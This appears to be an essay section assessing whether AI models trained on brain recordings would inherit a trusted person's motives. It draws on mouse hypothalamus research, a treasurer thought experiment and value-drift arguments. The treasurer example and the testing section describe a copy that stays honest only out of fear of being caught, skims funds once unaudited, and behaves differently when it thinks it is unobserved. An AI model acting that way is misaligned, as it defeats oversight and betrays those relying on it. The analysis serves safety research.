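An emulation that arrived before other advanced AI would make the world safer only if people could trust it. The usual argument that they could has three premises:

1. Some person has motives that make it reasonable to trust them with a certain amount of power.
2. A faithful copy of a person has that person's motives.
3. This model is a faithful copy of the person.

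If all three are true, it is reasonable to trust the model with as much power as the person. According to Rao, members of one working group at the 2024 Berkeley workshop went further and thought emulation could produce entities that are "aligned by default" and have superhuman abilities. The premises don't support this further claim, because nobody has seen how the person would behave with superhuman abilities.

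Mineault and colleagues question the first premise. People wage war, favor their own families and groups, and are easy to manipulate, and being very intelligent doesn't make them ethical. They think even choosing someone like Gandhi as the template would raise hard questions about identity and values. They also point out that identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy might turn out differently from the original if it had different experiences.

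These doubts apply to every kind of emulation, but the third premise is also doubtful for a model trained on recordings. Such a model can be inaccurate in some respects, but it has to reproduce the person's motives, and the recordings may not contain enough information about them.

### Signals from the body

Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that a model trained on neural activity would mostly lack human motivations. In his view, human motivation depends heavily on signals between the brain and the body, such as pain, hunger, hormone levels and the narrowing of blood vessels. Much of the processing happens in places that are hard to record, including the insular and cingulate cortex, the brainstem and the spinal cord. Someone following the 2021 proposal would therefore miss most of the incoming signals, the outgoing signals and the processing between them.

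Byrnes has since given another reason the deep regions matter. He thinks that the cortex and a few other large structures learn from experience, while the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain) and the brainstem largely determine which experiences count as rewards. If so, recordings of the cortex could show what a person has already learned to want, but not how they would come to want something new.

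Recent work on mice supports the idea that the state of the body changes what an animal wants. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) studied hypothalamic neurons that are active during hunger. These neurons increase the brain's dopamine response to food and reduce its response to other rewards, so a hungry mouse's interest shifts toward food. Hunger can also affect how animals treat each other. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* reports that hunger and hormones together determined whether mice attacked pups.

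Human recordings cover more of this system than Byrnes's list suggests, because fMRI can record the insular and cingulate cortex. *Human brain dynamics and spatiotemporal trajectories during threat processing* describes a model fitted to the brain activity of people facing a threat. The model settled into a different pattern of activity for each stage of the threat, and the pattern for near misses included increased activity in both regions.

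The hypothalamus and brainstem are much harder to record from. The human hypothalamus is only about a cubic centimeter, so a scanner that divides the brain into 2-millimeter cubes provides about 125 readings of it. Breathing and the pulse of nearby arteries also disturb the signal from the brainstem. Electrodes can reach deep structures, and Mineault and colleagues found that recordings from inside the heads of epilepsy patients make up more hours of public neural data than any other kind. But surgeons put those electrodes where they suspect seizures begin, which is rarely the hypothalamus or brainstem.

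Sharper scans might not be enough, because opposite responses from different neurons can cancel out. The study of attacks on pups recorded neurons in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. During attacks, some neurons became more active and others less, so the average hardly changed. Only recordings of single neurons showed that the area had entered a distinct state, which outlasted the individual attacks. Because fMRI pools the activity of so many neurons, it could easily miss such a state.

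Researchers can reach these regions in mice. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the International Brain Laboratory's dataset, which came from 699 electrode probes and covers 279 areas, including parts of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. The team placed the probes on a grid, so it recorded more from large regions than from small ones. Only 12% of the 621,733 recorded units were clearly single neurons. The team also recorded from some of the main regions that release neuromodulators, but did not identify which neurons release which chemical.

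A bigger limitation is that the mice had little opportunity to show different motives. Every mouse did the same task, turning a wheel to move a pattern to the center of a screen. A correct turn earned some water, and a mistake brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The mice never met a rival, a mate or a predator. They became slower and less accurate toward the end of a session, perhaps because they were less thirsty, but they could also have been tired. A model trained on this data could learn something about thirst but almost nothing about aggression or affection.

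Byrnes's objection is therefore right about current human recordings. For mice, the main problem is what the animals do during recording, which is easier to fix.

### Whether learning can fill the gaps

Byrnes considered the reply that a model could learn to fill in the signals nobody measured, and he called it reasonable. He gave the example of GPT-3, an early large language model that arguably learned an imperfect model of human thought, though its training data covered only a tiny part of what people perceive and do and included no brain activity.

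A model can learn a hidden signal that leaves regular traces in the recordings. Suppose a volunteer eats lunch at noon every day and becomes irritable at about 11:30. A model with no information about blood sugar can still predict the irritability by using the time of day as a substitute for hunger. But this substitute fails when the routine changes. If lunch is two hours late, the volunteer will probably get more irritable until they eat, while the model will still predict that their mood improves at noon.

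Researchers could avoid this error by recording meals or by measuring blood sugar with a skin patch. A watch can record heart rate. Hormones are harder to measure because most still require repeated blood or saliva samples. Better measurements of the body would be a cheap improvement to the 2021 recipe, which mentions wearable devices only for recording behavior.

Another way to fill the gaps is to use recordings from other brains. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* presents a method for estimating activity in a mouse's unrecorded brain areas, using recordings of those areas in other mice. To test it, the researchers hid one recorded area in each of 20 mice from the International Brain Laboratory's dataset. The eight areas tested were in the thalamus, hippocampus, cortex and midbrain, so the test doesn't show whether the method works for the hypothalamus. Nobody has the human hypothalamus recordings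 that such a method would need to learn from.

The example of GPT-3 also supports the safety argument less than it seems to. Language models learned how hungry, jealous or frightened people behave from the writing of a vast number of people. That helps in modeling people in general, but the safety argument depends on the model having the motives of one trusted person. Byrnes accepts that training AI to imitate people might make it safer than training it by trial and error, and that adding brain data might make it safer still. But he regards this as a different and weaker argument, because it no longer depends on the model being the same person as the one who is trusted.

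In a free run, a copy without a body never eats, so its developers have to decide whether it gets hungry. They could simulate hunger and meals or, in what sounds like the kinder choice, hold hunger at a constant comfortable level. The second option would keep the copy permanently in a state the original was in for only part of each day, and someone who is never hungry, tired or in pain may have rather different priorities.

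### An aggressive state in the mouse hypothalamus

The most direct evidence that a model can learn a drive from recordings comes from research on fighting in mice. Stimulating certain neurons in a small part of the hypothalamus makes a mouse attack, and silencing them prevents attacks. But very few of these neurons are active specifically during an attack, so it was unclear how they control aggression.

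Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, looked for the answer in the activity of the whole group. The data came from male mice that could move freely and carried miniature microscopes on their heads. Another mouse was put into the cage, and the microscope filmed the calcium signals of roughly 100 neurons. The team fitted a model that first compresses this activity into seven or eight numbers, *z*, and then describes how they change:

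*z*ₜ₊₁ = *A* · *z*ₜ + *B* · *u*ₜ

Here *u* is outside input (the distance and angle between the two mice), and *A* is a table of weights that determines how quickly each pattern of activity fades. The model could switch between three or four versions of *A*. It had no information about when the mice were fighting.

If a pattern has a time constant of *τ* seconds, the share of a disturbance that remains after *t* seconds is

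*e*^(−*t*/*τ*)

If a pattern of activity has a time constant of 5 seconds, less than 1% of it remains after half a minute, compared with 74% if the time constant is 100 seconds. In every mouse, the model had one pattern with a time constant of more than 50 seconds, much longer than the others. This makes the circuit an approximate line attractor, the type described earlier that stays at roughly the level where its input left it.

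The team compared this pattern with videos of the mice and found that it followed how aggressive the encounter had become. On a scale from 0 to 1, its level averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 while it mounted the intruder to show dominance, and 0.82 while it attacked. The level stayed high in the pauses between attacks and took tens of seconds to fall after the intruder was removed, so the pattern was not simply a record of the mouse's movements. Fitting the models without the distance and angle produced a similar pattern.

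The pattern differed between mice, which is the result most relevant to copying an individual. Across 14 animals, the time constant accounted for 77% of the variance in how much time each mouse spent attacking. Fitting a model to a few minutes of brain activity thus yielded a measure closely related to the animal's temperament.

However, Qian and colleagues later found in simulations that a fitted model can contain a line attractor that the brain lacks. Nair and colleagues acknowledged that only perturbation could show whether the brain has one.

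### Testing the state by stimulation

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues carried out that test in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024). They had to hold each mouse's head still to stimulate chosen neurons with light, so the mice couldn't fight. But many of the same neurons also respond when a mouse watches others fight. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the slow pattern were the same for watching as for fighting.

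The team let each mouse watch a fight and fitted a model to the activity of its neurons. After removing the fighters, they stimulated the five neurons that the model ranked as contributing most to the slow pattern, in two-second pulses with 20 seconds between them. If the line attractor was real, activity should have built up from one pulse to the next, and it did, until it leveled off after the third pulse. When the team stimulated neurons that contributed to a faster pattern, activity soon returned to about where it had been. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons did not move activity along either pattern. The fitted model responded to the same pulses much as the brain had.

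The model was trained on undisturbed activity, yet it identified which cells belonged to the slow pattern and predicted the effects of interfering with them. This is an impressive success, since many activity-trained models fail this kind of test. It also makes Qian's worry much less serious in this case.

Stimulating the neurons didn't obviously change the mice's behavior, perhaps because the mice couldn't fight or had nobody to fight. Vinograd and colleagues showed that the brain holds the state in the way the model predicted, but not that raising it by this amount makes a mouse more aggressive.

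Stimulating one neuron at a time showed that the cells behind the slow pattern influence each other. The stronger this influence was in a mouse, the longer the pattern's time constant. The mice were genetically almost identical, so Vinograd and colleagues suspect that experience can change the circuit. This is a problem for plans to fill in a person's temperament from other people's brains, since even close genetic matches may differ in this circuit.

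### What the hypothalamus models leave out

The fitted model reproduces the persistence of the aggressive state without representing what causes it. Vinograd and colleagues could reproduce the slow build-up in a simulated circuit only if the neurons affected each other through signals lasting about 20 seconds, far longer than ordinary synaptic signals. In *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*, Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues found strong evidence for such signals. They used gene editing to disable these neurons' receptors for oxytocin and vasopressin, two chemicals that also act as hormones. The mice attacked less and the line attractor disappeared, although the neurons' overall activity fell only slightly.

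A model that predicts overall activity well could therefore still be missing the drive. If someone trained it on normal mice and tested it on the edited mice, it might predict most of the activity but wrongly predict that the animals would stay angry.

The body can also switch a state of this kind on and off. *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor* (Liu, Nair and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for mating drive in female mice, which appeared and disappeared over several days as the animals' hormones changed. The model fitted to one female's neurons could predict their activity after a disturbance, but a model fitted on a day when the pattern was present would be wrong about a day when it was absent. To predict both, a model would need data from the whole cycle, and preferably hormone measurements.

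Nair, Vinograd and colleagues (2025) suggest in their review of this research, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, that line attractors may represent how intense an emotional state is and how long it lasts. Those are important parts of a motive, but a person's character depends at least as much on what makes them angry and what stops them from acting on that anger. A model of 100 neurons in the hypothalamus contains neither. For example, the only information it has about why a mouse attacks males and not females is that different neurons respond to each.

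The researchers also had advantages that nobody has when studying people. They knew from earlier experiments which small group of neurons to record, had genetically engineered those neurons to light up, and reached them by inserting a lens deep into the brain. The experiments show that recordings from the right cells can reveal a drive, but they give no reason to expect that a model trained on a person's cortex would acquire the drive without recordings from such cells.

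### Whether brain data favors safe models

Mineault and colleagues make a more general case for embodied digital twins, the models in virtual bodies mentioned earlier. They assume that only a small share of all possible intelligent systems would behave safely around people. Requiring a system to match neural activity and act through a body rules out many of those systems, and a wiring map or data from perturbation experiments would rule out more. They hope that a larger share of the remaining systems will be safe.

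Whether this works depends on which systems each requirement rules out. In terms of odds,

odds of safe after = odds of safe before × *P*(fits the data | safe) / *P*(fits the data | unsafe)

Suppose the odds that a capable system is safe are 1 to 99. If recordings of the visual cortex rule out 90% of the safe systems and 90% of the unsafe ones, the odds are still 1 to 99, even though the developers have learned a great deal about vision. If other recordings rule out half of the safe systems but 99% of the unsafe ones, the odds improve to about 1 to 2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the amount of brain data matters less than whether it bears on motives. Most of today's large datasets are recordings of animals or people watching a screen, which is closer to the first case.

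Mineault and colleagues say that the value of embodied digital twins for safety depends on assumptions that are difficult to evaluate, and that their central premise needs careful examination. They note that datasets may contain few examples of rare but critical situations, as with self-driving cars. Several groups have found that models generalize better with more varied data or a wiring map, but nobody has a precise mathematical theory of when such simulations remain stable, and a virtual world will differ from the real one.

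Their remedy for some of these problems could weaken the safety argument. They suggest training a virtual animal further in situations that the recordings rarely cover, either by imitation or by rewarding success, and compare this to how developers turn a language model into a chatbot. This is sensible for a virtual mouse. But if developers train a copy of a trusted person by rewarding it for success, its behavior in those situations comes from the rewards they chose rather than from the person. Those are the situations where people would most want to rely on the person's character.

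They also doubt that copying a whole person is the best use of neuroscience for safety. They prefer to identify strengths of the human brain, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate and understand other minds, and build those into AI without the brain's flaws. This avoids having to find a perfect person. But it gives up the main attraction of emulation, which is that copying a trustworthy person doesn't require understanding what makes them trustworthy.

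### Predicting what a person wants

Predicting someone's choices doesn't require sharing their desires. A husband who hates fish can still predict that his wife will order it if he knows her well. In a free run, however, an activity-trained model's predictions become its actions, so if it predicts that the person would order the fish, it orders the fish. As long as its predictions are right, nobody could tell from its behavior whether it wants what the person wants.

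A model that has learned a person's habits but not their goals may fail when the usual way of getting something stops working. Someone who wants fish and finds their usual restaurant closed will look for another one, but a model that has learned only that the person goes there on Fridays may not. Training on enough examples of people overcoming obstacles might help, but the more unusual the obstacle, the more it matters whether the model represents the goal or only the habits that usually serve it.

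The CATNIP Lab proposal, mentioned earlier for its emphasis on the body, tries to represent goals explicitly. It treats the brain as a controller, a system that acts to keep certain things the way it needs them to be. A thermostat is a simple example. Someone could predict when a heater turns on from the time of day, but a thermostat measures the room and also turns the heater on when someone opens a window. The proposal has three stages:

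1. Train a large network to predict missing parts of recordings of what an animal senses, does and has going on in its brain.
2. Use that network as the teacher for a smaller model that acts through a simulated body and learns to pursue goals, while still having to match the recordings.
3. Add anatomical detail, such as brain regions, cell types or a wiring map.

The smaller model can also have its rules of activity depend on a slowly changing context. In the proposal's notation, the function *f* that governs the brain's activity is drawn from a distribution

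*f* ~ *P*(*f* | *e*)

where *e* is a short code for the current context. An early version used two numbers for *e* to describe differences between monkeys, tasks and conditions in reaching movements. Hunger or hormone levels could be part of *e* in the same way, which would let one model cover both the days when a female mouse's mating drive is present and those when it is absent.

The hardest step is finding the goals. Researchers cannot specify them in advance, because an animal's drives include bodily needs, social motives and habits shaped by evolution. They can try to infer the goals from behavior, and the lab cites work that recovers both a system's dynamics and its goals from partial observations. But passive recordings are often consistent with several sets of goals, another case of the identifiability problem, so the lab considers active experiments necessary. It particularly recommends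 recording brain areas that are thought to represent goals.

Even with all this data, the lab does not expect to find a single correct model. It wants to understand how brains produce behavior, not to copy anyone. Still, its proposal addresses the problem that matters for the safety argument better than ordinary prediction does, because people could at least examine the goals a model has been given and compare them with what they know about the person.

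### An offer the volunteer never received

Suppose the volunteer is the treasurer of a small charity, whom everyone considers honest. For several years, researchers record how the treasurer responds to small temptations. Two models can explain the record. Model A avoids harming people, and model B avoids getting caught:

A: *v* = gain − 3 × harm

B: *v* = gain − 10 × chance of being caught

In both, the probability of accepting an offer is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*v*)). At a small charity, somebody is more likely to notice a dishonest act if it does more harm, so harm and the chance of being noticed rise together in every recorded situation.

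| Offer | Gain | Harm | Chance of being caught | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let a friend pay for lunch | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| Pad an expense claim | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 12% | 12% |
| Take credit for a colleague's work | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 2% | 2% |
| Skim from a national payment system that the copy runs without auditors | 10 | 10 | 0 | Almost 0% | Over 99.9% |

The models give identical probabilities for the first three offers, so they have identical errors on the training data, and recording the treasurer for another ten years at the charity would not distinguish them. The fourth offer is a distribution shift because the treasurer never had that much power, or any power without oversight. The two models respond to it in opposite ways.

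Brain recordings alone would not distinguish a response to harm from a response to the risk of being caught, because activity that rises with harm would also rise with that risk. They could help if researchers already knew which patterns of activity go with each, from experiments on other people in which harm and risk varied separately. This is an advantage over behavioral data alone, provided that the recordings cover the relevant parts of the brain.

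The treasurer's friends have a similar problem, because they have seen only the same small temptations, and the treasurer might not resist a large one either. That would be the only uncertainty with a faithful copy, but a trained model adds another, because training may have produced model B even if the treasurer is honest for the reason in model A.

The copy's situation would also differ from the treasurer's in many ways. The copy might run at high speed, work alongside thousands of copies of itself, and have no body or family. CATNIP Lab warns that models trained on fixed recordings can fail because their own actions take them into situations that the recordings rarely include. The lab also argues that an animal's lifetime is too short for any experiment to sample the full range of situations its brain evolved to handle. A powerful copy is especially exposed to this problem because it can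 change its surroundings more than the treasurer could.

### Value drift in faithful copies

A perfect copy would avoid the choice between models A and B, but its values could still change. Rao summarizes a talk at the Berkeley workshop by Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford, who used evolutionary theory to study this problem. She argued that a successful emulation would start with human values, so nobody would have to specify them. Whether those values last depends on which emulations get copied most.

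Suppose 99% of a group of emulations are reluctant to be copied and 1% are eager, and each round of copying produces 10% more copies of the eager ones. After *n* rounds, the ratio of eager to reluctant emulations is

(1 / 99) × 1.1ⁿ

which passes 1 after 49 rounds. Most of the group is now eager to be copied, although no individual has changed its mind. The same could happen with other traits that make emulations more useful to whoever pays for the computers, such as obedience or a willingness to work without rest. Avramidou thought people could influence the outcome by shaping the environment, for example so that emulations that cooperate with humans do well.

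People's values can also shift when they gain power, lose friends or grow old, and a copy that learns as a person does would presumably change in response to its own, much stranger life. Activity-trained models whose weights stay fixed are partly protected because they can't learn new values from experience, but they could still drift during a free run. Developers can also modify them easily, and each modification could change the model's motives, deliberately or by accident.

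### Tests for inherited motives

Testing whether a model generally resembles people would not be enough. Mineault and colleagues describe an "embodied Turing test", in which judges decide whether a virtual animal behaves as real members of its species do, including in environments where it was not trained. Model B would pass the human version of this test, since many people are honest mainly because they fear being caught.

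A better test would put the volunteer in situations where different motives would lead to different choices. For example, researchers could leave a wallet where the treasurer will find it when nobody is around. If keeping the wallet brings a gain of 1, causes a harm of 1 and carries no chance of being caught, model A keeps it 12% of the time and model B 73%. The researchers would leave a few dozen such situations out of the training data and check whether the copy chooses as the volunteer did. This would also provide some evidence about the volunteer. However, the copy must have good reason to believe that nobody is watching, which is difficult to arrange when its testers control its whole world. A model that returns wallets could also still fail when the stakes are a million times higher.

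Psychologists have a standard test for telling a goal from a habit. They teach a rat to press a lever for a certain food, then let it eat that food until it has had enough. A rat that was pressing because it wanted the food now presses less, even before the lever delivers any more, while a rat that was pressing out of habit carries on. Modelers could easily adapt this test. They could train a network on the rat's brain activity and behavior from before it ate its fill, add only the information that the rat has eaten, and check whether the network predicts the change in pressing.

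Researchers could run a similar test for bodily states by training a model on recordings from well-fed mice and testing it on hungry ones. Based on work by Bacharach and colleagues, they could check whether the model predicts a stronger dopamine response to food and a weaker one to other rewards. If it didn't, they could add measurements of hunger and see how much its predictions improved.

In mice, researchers could also manipulate a drive directly. Earlier experiments found that as stimulation of the aggression neurons increased, mice first sniffed, then mounted, then attacked. If a model of a freely moving mouse has captured this drive, raising the corresponding activity in the model should produce the same sequence. The test would cover fighting, which the mice in Vinograd's experiment couldn't do. Nobody will run such a test on a person, so its main use would be to find out whether any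 training method reliably captures drives before anyone applies it to human recordings.

Finally, testers could search for the copy's weaknesses. According to Rao, Mitelut's grant from Foresight included work on modeling reward and value and on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. For a copy of the treasurer, a program could generate thousands of offers and look for any that the copy accepts but the treasurer would refuse. The testers would have to ask the treasurer about the doubtful ones, and people don't always know what they would do. They would also have to repeat the search after every modification and at regular intervals, because the copy's behavior might change over time.
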